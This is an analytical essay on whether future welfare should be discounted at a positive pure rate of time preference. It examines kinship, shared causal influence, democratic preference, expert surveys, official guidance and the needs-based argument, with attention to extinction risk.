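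Mogensen could deny that weak ties add up. Sixteen great-great-grandparents who will never meet a child are a poor substitute for one mother, and much of what parents owe their children comes from raising them. This is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the rescue case, in which Hiroko and Nadezhda seem to have a joint reason to save both children because each woman contributes a reason of her own. The kinship argument works only if parents' reasons combine in this way and the weaker reasons of many great-grandparents do not. And if shared genes do not determine how strong a tie is, there is no particular reason to think that it halves with each generation, which leaves the figure of 2.3 percent unsupported.

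### Why kinship cannot support a constant rate

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that special ties cannot justify an ordinary discount rate, because they do not license people to discount grave harms and do not yield a constant rate. The rate would not be constant because people owe something even to complete strangers, and kinship adds to that minimum. As kinship fades, the addition shrinks towards zero but the minimum remains, so nobody should care less about a distant descendant than about a stranger alive today. Any constant positive rate would eventually give the descendant's welfare less weight than the stranger's.

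Mogensen accepts the point. A constant discount rate of 1.5 percent a year gives the welfare of people 500 years from now a weight of about 1/1,710. Anyone who applied that weight to their descendants would also have to value a benefit to one of their own people above the same benefit to 1,710 living strangers, which he considers excessive clan loyalty. He thinks the argument also applies to the world community, even though no living person is a stranger to it. There could have been human beings on another planet, and he thinks it morally arbitrary that there are none, so their absence should not affect how steeply we may discount our descendants. In the 2019 version of his paper, he suggests that the weight of future welfare should never fall below 1/500, apart from any allowance for extinction. At 2.3 percent a year, it would reach that floor after about 270 years.

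If δ falls over time, plans can change predictably. A government in 2026 might prefer a large benefit in 2226 to a smaller one in 2196, and a government in 2195 might reverse the choice. Broome regards such reversals as irrational. Mogensen replies that attitudes can be inconsistent only if they belong to one outlook. Two people who disagree about a claim are not thereby inconsistent, and the governments of 2026 and 2195 would represent different people with different loyalties. This is a good answer for governments that far apart, but it is less helpful when a finance ministry has to complete a project, such as a tunnel, begun under the previous minister.

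The kinship argument also distinguishes what people may do from what they must do. Parents may put themselves first, but they may also sacrifice themselves for their children. Some partiality among descendants is required, however, because a parent who cared no more for a son than for a stranger would deserve criticism. Mogensen thinks that this required partiality is much weaker than the partiality that is permitted. A mother may buy her child an expensive present instead of buying a cheap one and donating to children in extreme poverty, but she does not have to. On this view, a government would have no duty to discount at the highest permissible rate.

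### The bunker

Kinship is only loosely connected with time. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends the bolder view that closeness in time always strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives. He imagines a woman who will spend the rest of her life in a military bunker with two missile launchers. One missile will kill all 5,000 people in Town One in five days, and the other will kill all 6,000 people in Town Two in seventy years. She can disarm only one. Many of the people Lloyd has discussed the case with thought she should save Town One.

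Their answer requires only a small discount rate. Saving the smaller town takes priority if 5,000 is greater than 6,000 × e^(−70δ), which holds when δ is above about 0.26 percent a year. The answer may not require any pure time preference, because someone might evacuate the second town or disarm the missile within the seventy years. Lloyd stipulates that this will not happen, but people do not always fully accept a stipulation. If they assume a one-in-six chance of a later rescue, the expected deaths in the second town fall to 5,000, the same as in the first.

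A survey published in 2003 by the psychologist Shane Frederick gives Lloyd some support. The median respondent regarded saving 324 lives in 100 years as equivalent to saving 100 this year, which implies a δ of about 1.2 percent. Yet 64 percent also said that a death from pollution in 100 years was as bad as one next year. Lloyd sees no conflict, because two deaths can be equally bad while the duty to prevent the nearer one is stronger. That is a fair reading, and any defence based on partiality depends on this distinction. However, as Lloyd acknowledges, Frederick warned that respondents may have doubted whether the later lives would be saved, and that being asked the question may have led them to think future lives ought to count for less.

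Pigou's complaint about faulty foresight is hard to apply to the bunker case. People may picture their own old age dimly, but 6,000 strangers in seventy years are not much harder to imagine than 5,000 strangers this week. Lloyd adds that we can stipulate that the towns are very similar, with little technological or social change between the two dates.

To explain why time should matter, Lloyd introduces a person's region of moral concern, which is everything that the laws of nature allow her to affect from where she is now. The woman in the bunker can affect almost anything on Earth over the next seventy years, and so can a resident of Town One five days from now. A resident of Town Two in seventy years can affect none of it, because causes do not work backwards. The woman therefore shares a large moral burden with people in Town One that neither she nor they share with people in Town Two.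 Lloyd suggests that this shared burden creates a special obligation, as friendship does. Distance in space does not affect the duty to save, because any two people she could rescue at the same moment have regions that overlap equally with hers.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2024), in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, doubt that sharing a burden creates the kind of tie that would justify favouring nearer generations. They describe a divorced couple, George and Jane, who have become strangers but still share duties to their children, their dog and their maid. If George can save only Jane or their daughter Judy from a burning building, he should obviously save Judy, although he shares more duties with Jane. Lloyd can reply that his account concerns what people could affect, not the duties they actually have, so Beard and Kaczmarek offer a second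 case. People alive today might have owned slaves, and would then have owed reparations that no future person could share. Beard and Kaczmarek think it would be absurd if that mere possibility strengthened what people today owe one another.

The slavery case is strained, but the worry behind it is a good one. Friends have usually done something together, whereas the woman in the bunker has never met anyone in Town One. Being able to affect the same events is a very weak relationship. The account also gives no priority to beings that lack moral agency, which Lloyd accepts. It seems to follow that the babies of Town One have no stronger claim on the woman than the babies of Town Two, which is surely not what people had in mind when they chose the smaller town.

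Like Parfit, Lloyd rejects constant positive discount rates, because any such rate would eventually put one life today ahead of a billion later ones. The weight he gives to later generations therefore levels off above zero, as Mogensen's does, and can produce the same reversals. Lloyd defends these reversals with the example of a man who endows a charity while married to an archaeologist, knowing that he will later be widowed and marry a cancer researcher. His strongest obligations will change when he remarries, so he has some reason now to tie the money to his first wife's museum, even if he expects to act rightly later.

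### People whom only the present can help

Beard and Kaczmarek draw a different lesson from the direction of causation. People in 2226 can be helped by everyone who lives between now and then, while people suffering today can be helped only by those alive today. They compare this to a mining disaster that has trapped injured miners in two shafts, A and B, joined by a tunnel so steep that people can pass only from A to B. An uninjured miner in A can help one person in either shaft. They think she should give priority to shaft A, because nobody in B can come to help. If every able miner treated all the injured alike, those in B would receive more care in total than those in A.

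In another example, either of two able miners in one shaft could save a third miner. In a second shaft, 200 able miners could save up to 100 others, each of whom needs only one rescuer. A miner who does nothing in the first shaft leaves the rescue to one colleague. In the second, 99 others could also do nothing and everyone could still be saved. The reason to act seems stronger when there are fewer potential rescuers.

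This is the most attractive argument for favouring nearer generations. It starts from the premise that everyone should receive equal care, which people who weight all generations equally can accept, and it does not require affection for kin or contemporaries. But it depends on later people actually helping. Beard and Kaczmarek ask what we should do if a crystal ball showed that future people would neglect one another, but they leave that question for later work.

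They do not give a formula. The simplest formula would divide the care each person should receive into equal shares, one for each generation able to provide it. The present generation would provide all the care for its own members, half of the care for the next generation and a third for the one after. The table compares this formula with the two kinship rules, using generations of 30 years. The last column gives the value of a million years of constant welfare, in years of present welfare.

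| Rule | Weight after 30 years | After 300 years | After 3,000 years | Value of a million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern halves each generation | 0.5 | 0.001 | below 10⁻³⁰ | 60 |
| The same, with a floor of 1/500 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.002 | about 2,060 |
| Equal shares of care | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.01 | about 330 |

All three rules start with a discount rate of 2.3 percent a year, but they differ greatly after a few centuries. The equal-shares rule answers Parfit's objection no better than the halving rule does, because its yearly rate declines as the number of generations grows.

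The argument also counts only future help. People alive today have already inherited language, farming, vaccines and much else from perhaps 10,000 earlier generations. If equal care is measured over all of history, a person born ten generations from now will have had 10,010 generations of helpers, only negligibly more than people alive today. Beard and Kaczmarek therefore need a reason to ignore past help. The natural one is that nobody can change it, but a fair parent dividing an inheritance considers what each child has already received, which can't be changed either.

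### Time preference and the risk of extinction

Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that time preference probably does not weaken the case for reducing existential risk. They concede that it weakens the duty to prevent extinction compared with doing nothing for the future, but consider this effect small and unimportant. It also weakens the duty to make a flourishing future slightly better, so preventing extinction becomes more important relative to other ways of helping future people, such as hurrying to settle other planets.

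The claim about relative importance is convincing, but the reduction is small only for some risks and discount rates. A constant rate of 3 percent reduces the loss from an extinction in 200 years to about a month of present welfare. The mineshaft example supports the conclusion better when the danger is close. Only people alive in the next 20 years can prevent an extinction that is 20 years away, and if they failed, there would be no later generations to help. Later people depend on the present for their existence as completely as the miners in A depend on A, so we cannot justify caring less about them on the grounds that others could help.

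Lloyd comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. He considers a philanthropist with $3,500, enough to save one life by preventing malaria. On the most favourable estimate he cites, spending the same money on preventing extinction from biotechnology would add 500 lives in expectation, at $7 each. Most of those lives would be in the very distant future, so preventing malaria takes priority if the minimum weight given to distant lives is somewhat below 1/500. Lloyd finds such a low minimum reasonably plausible, but Mogensen thinks the weight should never fall below 1/500. The cost estimate is at least as uncertain as the minimum weight. At the top of the range Lloyd cites, each added life costs $7,000, and preventing malaria is the better use of the money even without discounting.

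### A division of labour between generations

The philosopher Joseph Heath defends δ partly by arguing that a zero rate, taken literally, has either absurd or extremely radical implications (Heath 2017, in *Climate Ethics*). His main worry is excessive sacrifice, but there are others. Eden (2023) shows that, under standard assumptions, a society that values future generations as much as current ones must also put the interests of the young before those of the elderly. The clinic's discount by age has this effect. In 2045, when Ruth is 70 and Maya is 45, a 3 percent discount from birth gives Ruth's year a weight of 0.12 and Maya's 0.26. Some people would welcome that result, and those who think a person should care equally about every year of her own life can avoid it.

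*Positive Social Time Preference*, a chapter of Heath's 2021 book, explores three ways of defending a discount on welfare. One argument Heath has used compares generations to town councils. A council looks after its own residents because it knows their needs and can meet them more cheaply, not because people in the next town matter less. In the same way, each generation could take responsibility mainly for itself and the one or two after it, with δ as the rule for dividing that responsibility.

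The philosopher Christian Tarsney objects that this counts the difficulty of helping distant people twice, because economists' estimates of cost and probability already include it. In climate policy, distant people may even be easier to help, because cutting emissions now can do more to reduce harm in 150 years than harm in 50. Tarsney adds that favouring one's own constituents supports a flat discount on everyone else's interests, whenever they live. People born in 2200 and 2500 are equally absent from today's electorate, so the weight given to their interests should drop once and then stay level. Heath's argument, like the others, therefore does not support a constant discount rate.

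### Imposing a risk

Parfit's objection about grave harms is harder to answer. He wrote that when people inflict such harms, "special relations make no moral difference". Mogensen finds this hard to believe. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a mother diverts it onto a side track. Her reasons against diverting it are much stronger if her own child is on that track than if a stranger is. Mogensen also appeals to what Parfit called the non-identity problem. A large policy affects who meets whom and which children are born, so in a few centuries there may be nobody alive who would have existed without it. On some accounts, the policy cannot have harmed these people. Mogensen concludes only that a special duty against harming is difficult to apply to them, not that their suffering is unimportant.

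The trolley case supports a weaker conclusion than his argument needs. The mother has extra reason to protect her child, but the stranger still has the ordinary protection against being killed. Partiality gives people a good deal of freedom to choose whom they help, but very little to choose whom they endanger. The mother may spend £500 on her child's birthday instead of giving it to charity, but she may not take the £500 from a stranger, or light the party with a generator whose fumes drift into a neighbour's bedroom.

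Lloyd is willing to extend his discount to harm. Friendship strengthens the duty not to hurt someone as well as the duty to help them, and he thinks closeness in time may do the same. Some people told him that if one may kill a stranger today only to save at least n others, then one may cause a death in 50 years to save n − 1 others at that time. If so, the duty not to kill weakens faster with time than the duty to save. Lloyd leaves open whether the discounts for harming and helping are the same. Such intuitions are weak evidence for a rule about risks to whole populations.

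The arguments of Beard and Kaczmarek and of Heath are about helping people, and neither extends easily to endangering them. A miner in shaft A who rolls rocks down the tunnel cannot excuse himself by saying that the people in shaft B have plenty of rescuers. A town council may not poison the river just because the people downstream have their own council. Tarsney similarly argues that a state may have only a weak duty to relieve a famine abroad, but that its duty not to cause one does not weaken with distance.

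Mogensen suggests that his world-community standpoint also suits decisions about dangerous biotechnology and artificial intelligence. Much of the danger in both fields comes from what people alive today build and release, so regulators are usually deciding how much risk some people may impose on others. A discount that applies only to helping future people would not settle that question.

Extinction would kill everyone alive at the time and prevent later people from existing. Someone who risks causing it within the next few decades cannot use the non-identity problem to excuse harming people who have already been born. But people who never exist are not harmed in the ordinary sense, so a duty not to inflict harm covers the deaths and probably not the later lives that extinction would prevent. A person who favours nearer generations could therefore discount those later lives heavily but would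 still have to count some eight billion deaths in full.

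## The case for following people's actual preferences

A government can defend discounting future welfare by arguing that its citizens care less about people who will live later, and that a democratic government should not overrule them. It need not claim that anyone ought to favour nearer generations. Economists call this the descriptive approach because it takes the discount rate from what people do or say. The prescriptive approach, which Pigou and Ramsey followed, bases the rate on ethical argument.

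### A government of the living

The economist Stephen Marglin made the classic democratic case in the early 1960s. He wanted the government's welfare function to "represent only the preferences of present individuals", and he took it as an axiom that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of current members of the body politic. To do otherwise was "an authoritarian rejection of individual preferences".

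Suppose citizens would rather have a hospital now than a higher flood barrier to protect people in 2150, but the finance ministry builds the barrier because its economists agree with Sidgwick that welfare matters equally whenever it occurs. The citizens can reasonably ask who gave the ministry that authority. It does not overrule their taste for football or foreign holidays, so it needs a special reason to overrule their preference for earlier benefits.

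*Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Robinson 1990) points out that David Hume and Jeremy Bentham knew people discount the future but did not think policy should follow that preference. Hume thought that no human quality causes "more fatal errors in our conduct" than the preference for what is near, and he explained government partly as a remedy for it. Bentham blamed low saving on irrational time preference and expected legislators to correct it. According to Robinson, economists gave preferences their present authority only after the 1930s, when they stopped asking what people need and asked only what they want. Marglin could reply that Bentham's legislator is the sort of official he objects to.

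Marglin's principle does not necessarily support discounting at market interest rates, however. He argued that people may want to save more together than any of them would save alone. Suppose £1 invested today yields £2 for people in 2126, and a woman values £1 for them as much as 1p for herself. Acting alone, she would give up £1 for something worth 2p to her, so she doesn't invest. If her town instead collects £1 from each of its 1,000 residents, she still pays only £1, but the people of 2126 gain £2,000, which is worth £20 to her. She might well vote for such a levy, even after allowing for her neighbours' losses, but her private saving would not reveal this.

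### Nordhaus against Stern

Nordhaus relied on markets to criticize the discount rate in Stern's 2006 review. Stern discounted goods at 1.4 percent, while most economists writing about climate change at the time used 4 to 6 percent. Nordhaus replied that the rate on goods reflects the return on capital, which anyone can observe, and he cited figures of around 6 percent. As Greaves describes the objection, Nordhaus thought Stern's choices were inconsistent with observed returns. If the observed return were even 4 percent, and consumption grew at Stern's 1.3 percent, Stern would have to raise δ to 2.7 percent or η to 3 to satisfy the Ramsey formula.

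Nordhaus deferred to the market for two reasons. The first was opportunity cost. If a climate project returns 2 percent and displaces an investment that would have returned 6 percent, even people in 2126 are worse off. The second was democracy, since interest rates reflect how much consumption people are willing to give up now for more later. Nordhaus accused Stern of adopting "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner" and perhaps "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire". Another economist, Martin Weitzman, called Stern's position paternalistic.

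The argument from opportunity cost gives a good reason to avoid bad investments, but it does not support a positive δ. Greaves separates the question of whether a project is better than consuming the money now from the question of whether it is better than every other investment. If society saves too little, a project can easily be better than consumption but worse than another investment. The government should then choose the better investment, but this does not justify caring less about the people who will benefit. Robinson describes how economists learned to account for opportunity cost by first raising the project's cost to allow for the private investment it displaces, and then discounting its effects at a rate based only on people's preferences between earlier and later consumption. The case for a positive δ therefore depends on the argument from democracy.

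Market returns restrict δ much less than the dispute suggests. Dasgupta (2008), in *Discounting climate change*, reports that Nordhaus's 1994 book used a δ of 3 percent and an η of 1. In the later work that Greaves cites, Nordhaus used a δ of 1 percent and an η of 2. With growth of 2 percent a year, both pairs fit the same 5 percent return. The choice between them hardly matters for most climate damage, because the calculation uses r. But only δ matters for the survival of humanity, and lowering it from 3 to 1 percent triples the value of the future if welfare stays constant. Stern could also have satisfied Nordhaus by raising η to 3 and leaving δ at 0.1 percent. One can therefore accept everything Nordhaus said about interest rates and still count distant welfare almost in full.

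Dasgupta criticised both sides. He pointed out that Stern, and before him the economist William Cline, based η on consumer behaviour but δ on the views of philosophers. He called this "neither good economics nor good philosophy". He credited Nordhaus with consistency and described his method as an interesting, democratic move, but thought it unsuitable for climate change. A power station can earn its owner a good return while doing more damage than it is worth, because the owner does not pay for the damage. The return to society might then be negative even though every observable market return is positive.

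### Saving for oneself

Most of the choices behind market interest rates also concern people's own lifetimes. A couple who pay into a pension, for example, consume less in their forties so that they can consume more in their seventies. As Greaves notes, evidence that people discount their own future welfare is presumably irrelevant to how governments should treat later generations. Nordhaus could answer that people also save for their children, and some do, but an interest rate combines the effects of both kinds of saving with those of taxes, risk and bank regulation.

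Dasgupta has sketched a model that separates impatience about one's own future from concern for the next generation. A mother may discount her own later years as steeply as she likes, but she gives each child's lifetime well-being the same weight as her own. She might carry a credit card balance and neglect her pension while caring about her daughter's life as much as her own. An economist who inferred δ from her borrowing would describe her impatience accurately but be wrong about her attitude to the next generation. The standard welfare sum cannot represent her, because it treats a person's later years and somebody else's later life in the same way.

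Even people's impatience is hard to measure. When Shane Frederick, George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue reviewed the experiments in 2002, they found estimated yearly discount rates ranging from minus 6 percent, which means people prefer to wait, to infinity, which means they don't care about the future at all. The estimates were not converging over time. A government that wanted to follow its citizens' time preference would have to choose which experiment to rely on.

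### Asking about future lives

A more direct method is to ask people about lives other than their own. Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney did this in surveys of about 3,000 American households, published in 1994. They asked people to choose between a programme that would save lives now and an equally expensive one that would save more lives later. By varying the numbers of lives, they estimated that the median respondent considered saving one life now as good as saving six in 25 years or 44 in a century.

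Frederick's 2003 survey, which Lloyd used in his defence of special obligations, gave very different results. The table compares the answers.

| Survey question | Later lives equal to one life now | Implied δ |
|---|---|---|
| Cropper and colleagues: lives saved in 25 years | 6 | 7.2% |
| Cropper and colleagues: lives saved in 100 years | 44 | 3.8% |
| Frederick: lives saved in 100 years | 3.24 | 1.2% |
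| Frederick: how bad a pollution death is in 100 years | 1 | 0% |

Over the same century, the median answer ranges from one life to 44, depending on the question. In Frederick's survey, 64 percent of respondents gave the answer in the last row. A democratic government could cite these surveys to support almost any δ between 0 and 7 percent, and choosing which question to rely on would be as much an ethical decision as Stern's choice of zero.

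People also don't seem to discount at a constant rate. The two medians from Cropper and colleagues imply 7.2 percent a year over the first 25 years and only about 2.7 percent over the next 75. In studies published in 2017, Rebecca McDonald and colleagues found that participants' answers best fitted a subadditive pattern, which means that people discount a long period more heavily when it is divided into shorter ones. A government that followed such preferences would discount 2076 differently depending on whether it asked people about fifty years at once or about five decades in turn.

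### Late or merely unknown

People may care less about someone in 2226 because they have no connection with that person, which is also why they care less about a stranger across town. The bias would then be social, and time would matter only because nearly all of a person's friends and close relatives are alive at roughly the same time as that person.

Some psychological evidence supports this. People seem to prefer good things sooner mainly when those things are their own experiences. In experiments, the preference becomes much weaker, and sometimes disappears, when people choose for somebody else or consider things they won't experience, such as what others say behind their backs. It also seems to depend on how long the wait feels. A passenger who expects to sleep through a ten-hour flight is less impatient for breakfast than one who will be awake. Nobody alive today will experience the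 wait until 2226, so this kind of impatience is unlikely to explain people's attitudes to those living then.

Cowen and Parfit asked readers to imagine dying of cancer at 21 because Cleopatra had wanted a second helping of dessert. She might well have preferred the dessert to a distant stranger's life. But it is hard to believe that she would have cared more about a victim in 1522 than about one in 2022, since they were equally remote from her. Yet a discount of 3 percent a year would give the 1522 victim about three million times the weight of the 2022 victim.

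The value of preventing extinction depends greatly on why people discount future lives. The median respondent in Cropper and colleagues' survey gave a life in 100 years 1/44 of the weight of a life now. If that reflects a constant δ of 3.8 percent, the entire future is worth about 26 years of present welfare, however long humanity lasts. If it reflects the weight people give to strangers, that weight should be about the same for a stranger in 3026 or 30,026. A million years of constant welfare would then be worth almost 23,000 years of present welfare, even though respondents gave little weight to each person in it.

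The social explanation does not fit that survey perfectly. The people the earlier programme would save were strangers too, so respondents must have felt closer to strangers of their own time, or suspected that it would save some people they knew. There is little direct evidence so far about how social closeness extends to future people. In the usual experiment, developed by Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin, participants imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them and choose between money for themselves and money for the person at, say, number 20. The amount they will give up falls quickly at first, then more slowly, as the recipient gets further down the list. This measures generosity to acquaintances, not to people born in 2226.

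If the bias is social, it is also harder to defend as a basis for public policy. Voters care more about their own friends than about other people's, but they would be appalled if a hospital put the health minister's friends at the front of the queue. These loyalties largely cancel out among the living, because nearly everyone is close to a voter. People in 2226 have no friends among today's voters, so a government that added up today's loyalties would give them very little weight, even though nobody had decided that they deserved so little.

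### Those who cannot vote

The democratic argument is most convincing when the people who choose also bear the consequences. A man who spends his pension early can say that the old age at stake is his own, and Weitzman's complaint about paternalism has some force in his case, but this defense doesn't extend to choices about someone else's old age. In 1860, a British government that followed its voters' preferences about married women's property would have been following the preferences of men. Even an accurate record of what those men wanted would have been no evidence of how much women's interests should count.

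Marglin could rightly point out that Parliament cannot give the unborn the vote, as it did women. Someone living therefore has to decide on their behalf, but this does not mean the decision should reflect only what the living want for themselves. Children cannot vote either, and few people think that a town with many childless voters may therefore discount a child's broken leg. Pigou's view of government as a trustee for the unborn is at least as natural a reading of democracy as Marglin's axiom, and Greaves treats the choice between them as open.

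Later voters can correct many of their predecessors' mistakes. If voters in 2026 set pensions too low, voters in 2046 can raise them. But no later electorate can reverse an extinction, and after a permanent loss of control there might be no electorate able to change anything. A preference for the present therefore deserves the least deference in decisions about these risks, where a high δ would make the most difference, because such decisions can take away the choices of every later majority.

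The accusation of authoritarianism fits some prescriptive economists better than others. Greaves reports a reply by Cowen, Parfit and Broome, who see a document like Stern's review as a contribution to democratic debate. Voters were free to reject Stern's argument. Dasgupta doubts that philosophers who tell taxpayers to deliberate more will impress them. He says that if people remain unpersuaded by a δ near zero, their view should count equally and economists should also show the results at other rates. This is a reasonable rule for writing reports. If the public hears the arguments and still prefers a δ of 2 percent, a government that uses that rate has a democratic mandate, but people in 2226 would still have grounds for complaint.

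### What the experts recommend

Governments that do not poll the public often consult specialists. In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) approached 627 economists who had published on discounting in leading journals since 2000. They asked for a single value of δ for public projects with effects more than a century away. Of the 197 responses they used, 180 gave a δ. The mean was 1.10 percent, the median 0.50 percent and the most common answer zero. About 38 percent of those who answered chose 0.1 percent or less, and the highest value was 8 percent. A report by the UN's climate panel had claimed a broad consensus for a rate at or near zero, but Drupp and colleagues could not confirm it.

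Any of the three figures could represent "the expert view". With constant welfare, the first caps the value of the future at about 91 years of welfare, the second caps it at 200 years, and the third sets no cap. The method of averaging also matters. At the mean rate of 1.10 percent, welfare in 200 years has a weight of 0.11. Averaging the experts' individual weights for that year instead, as Weitzman proposed for uncertain discount rates, gives more than 0.3, because experts with rates near zero still give the distant future substantial weight while the others give it almost none.

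Drupp and colleagues also asked economists how much justice towards future generations should influence the overall discount rate, compared with forecasts of market returns. On average, the economists gave justice 62 percent of the weight, and 80 percent of them thought both should have some influence. Few economists, then, hold the purely descriptive view that Nordhaus defended against Stern. But how much weight they give to market returns has a large effect on the rate they recommend. The survey's estimates imply that those who relied entirely on market returns would recommend an r about 2 percentage points higher than those who relied entirely on justice.

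Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) put the same questions to philosophers in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. They identified 46 with relevant publications, and 29 responded, but only 14 were willing to name a δ. The median was 0.075 percent, well below the economists' 0.5 percent, although a few philosophers gave high values. One philosopher commented that time itself has no moral significance, while another thought it acceptable, and in many contexts required, to give more weight to people nearer and dearer to us.

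The two professions nevertheless recommended the same average discount rate on goods, 2.27 percent. The median philosopher chose a lower δ than the median economist but a higher η, 1.25 rather than 1. These differences almost cancelled out in a climate model, which put the social cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2020 at $219 with the philosophers' values and $227 with the economists'. This agreement would not extend to extinction, where growing wealth does not matter and η drops out. Welfare in 200 years has a weight of 0.86 at the philosophers' median δ and 0.37 at the economists', and the entire future counts for at most about 1,300 years of welfare at today's level with the philosophers' δ and 200 years with the economists'.

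It isn't clear what such surveys should settle. If δ ought to reflect citizens' preferences, there is little reason to ask economists, and if it is an ethical question, the number of experts who hold a view is a weak argument for it. Some of the people best placed to answer have also been unwilling to give a number. In an earlier survey, Weitzman asked for one constant discount rate on goods for several centuries. Dasgupta did not reply because he thought an answer would force him to assume that consumption would change at a constant rate for the whole period. Of the 29 philosophers who replied to Nesje and colleagues, 14 gave no numbers.

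### Official rates

Official guidance varies too. The British Green Book sets δ, the rate of pure time preference, at 0.5 percent and lists its allowance for catastrophic risk separately. Its 2022 edition used this δ for ordinary spending but also provided a second schedule of discount rates for testing projects with very long-term effects, where later generations have most at stake. That schedule sets δ to zero, so it starts at 3 percent instead of 3.5.

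The United States takes its main discount rates from markets rather than building them up from a δ. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions for analysing regulations, uses 3 percent, based on the return on government debt, and 7 percent, based on the return on private capital. It applies the same rates to health as to money, so preventing a death in 100 years counts for about 5 percent as much as preventing one now at the lower rate, and about 0.1 percent as much at the higher. It also allows a further calculation at a lower positive rate when a rule has important effects on later generations. A revision in November 2023 reduced the main rate to 2 percent, again based on the return on government debt. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to withdraw the revision and reinstate the 2003 text.

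Germany's environment agency publishes estimates of climate damage at two values of δ. Its 2020 guidance estimated the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at €195 when δ is 1 percent and €680 when δ is zero. Dasgupta asked for this kind of comparison, and it lets German voters see that more than two-thirds of the higher figure depends on whether their descendants' welfare counts as much as their own.

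## The case for discounting once basic needs are met

Another case for discounting is the needs argument. Suppose a government has made sure that people in 2226 will have clean water, enough food and decent health care. It might conclude that it has done what it owes them, and that it may now give any further improvement in their lives less weight than an improvement in the lives of its current citizens.

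1. Future people have a claim on the present generation to enough to meet their basic needs, and the claim is equally strong whenever they live.
2. Once the present generation has secured those needs, future people have only a weaker claim to anything more, or no claim at all.
3. A generation may give less weight to benefits that others have little or no claim to.
4. So once the present generation has secured future people's basic needs, it may discount their welfare at a positive δ.

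The needs argument avoids the most embarrassing result of ordinary discounting, which at 3 percent a year gives a child's hunger in 2226 about 0.002 of the weight of the same hunger today. A supporter of the needs argument counts both children's hunger in full and applies δ only to things like longer holidays and larger houses. Parfit's objection that special ties do not entitle anyone to discount grave harms therefore has much less force here.

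But the people who accept the first premise, called sufficientarians, usually reject the conclusion. They think the first or only requirement of justice is that everyone has enough. According to Kyllönen's *Intergenerational Sufficientarianism, Climate Change and Discounting*, they typically give people's needs the same moral weight in every generation, and have argued from this that pure time discounting cannot be justified. They may still discount for other reasons, such as uncertainty about what future people will need.

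Much depends on how the second premise is read, and there are at least three readings. It may mean that a benefit matters less when it goes to someone who already has enough. It may mean that a generation that has secured the basic needs of future generations has met its duties of justice and may then favour itself. Or it may mean only that the duty to save ends once a society reaches a certain stage of development.

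### Needs and wishes

Meyer and Pölzler argue in *Basic Needs and Sufficiency* that the present generation ought to enable future generations to meet their basic needs, such as those for drinkable water, food and health care. Something is a need because of the damage a person suffers without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* gives the example of food. Going without it leads to apathy, organ damage or death, whatever a person's nationality, social status or religion, whereas going without opera can make people miserable only if they like opera.

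In *Enough for the Future*, Meyer and Roser give needs priority over wishes. If one person needs something that another merely wishes to have, the person who needs it should get it, other things being equal. They offer this only as a sketch, and admit that someone would still have to specify which activities or goods a sufficiently good life requires.

Needs are also a convenient measure of what people owe to the distant future. Nobody can predict the technology of 2226 or how people will choose to live, so nobody can say how well off they will be overall, but they will almost certainly need food. Meyer and Roser also use needs to address the non-identity problem. On their account, an act can harm people by causing them to fall below a level they are entitled to reach, even if they would never have existed without the act.

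Even a short list of basic needs can take a great deal to meet. Schuppert, in *Satisfying Future People's Basic Needs*, argues that future generations should have a range of possible "need satisfiers" for each need, so that they can choose how to meet it. A store of wheat might keep people alive, but to choose between wheat, rice and fish they will need good soil and living seas. The more the present generation has to preserve, the longer it will be before the needs argument allows any discounting.

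### Benefits to people who already have enough

Sufficientarians disagree about how much more a needy person's claims should count. Meyer and Roser distinguish a weak view from a strong one. On the weak view, a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is, but this extra weight falls to zero at the sufficiency threshold, above which a unit of welfare counts the same for everybody. Many small benefits to comfortable people can then outweigh one benefit to somebody in need. On the strong view they cannot, because any improvement below the threshold takes precedence over improvements above it, however many there are.

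Neither view mentions dates. Suppose for simplicity that a unit of welfare counts four times as much when it goes to a person below the needs threshold. The table shows what this implies for δ by comparing the weight of one unit under three rules.

| Rule | Comfortable person, 2026 | Needy person, 2026 | Comfortable person, 2226 | Needy person, 2226 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs count four times, no δ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
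| Needs count four times, δ of 1% for everyone | 1 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Needs count four times, δ of 1% only above the threshold | 1 | 4 | 0.14 | 4 |

Supporters of the needs argument recommend the rule in the last row. But the idea that benefits matter less to people who have enough supports only the rule in the top row. Both comfortable people have enough, so the idea is as much a reason to discount the one living now as the one living in 2226. Supporters need the exemption for needy people because without it, as the middle row shows, a needy person in 2226 counts for about half as much as a comfortable person today.

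Supporters can reply that later people will mostly be richer, so a rule that gives less weight to high welfare will mainly affect them. This is right as long as growth continues, but the lower weight would then depend on how well people live rather than when they live. It would stop falling if growth stopped, and it would never apply to someone who was poor in 2226.

The Ramsey formula already accounts for later people's wealth through ηg, and economists often treat η as a measure of how much a society dislikes inequality. Kyllönen therefore uses η rather than δ to examine how different views of the threshold should affect the discount rate.

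### Where enough begins

The philosopher Richard Arneson and others have objected that any threshold is arbitrary. Welfare rises by small steps from misery to luxury, and it is hard to see why one of those steps should make such a large moral difference. Meyer and Roser take this objection seriously. They defend a threshold only between generations. For people who are alive at the same time, they find the priority view plausible, which has no threshold and holds that benefits matter more the worse off a person is.

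The best reply is that needs are not arbitrary, because starvation and disease damage everyone. This works well for water and calories but less well for health care, which has no natural stopping point between a childhood vaccine and a gene therapy that costs a million pounds. The boundary of need will therefore be vague, which is a bigger problem for the needs argument than for ordinary sufficientarianism. If δ is 1 percent a year and applies only above the threshold, a person just below the threshold in 2226 counts in full, while a neighbour just above it has a weight of 0.14. A tiny difference in welfare thus makes a sevenfold difference in weight. By 2526 the neighbour's weight is 0.007, and the difference is nearly 150-fold. A supporter could phase δ in gradually as welfare rises, but that would abandon the idea that securing needs is what makes discounting legitimate.

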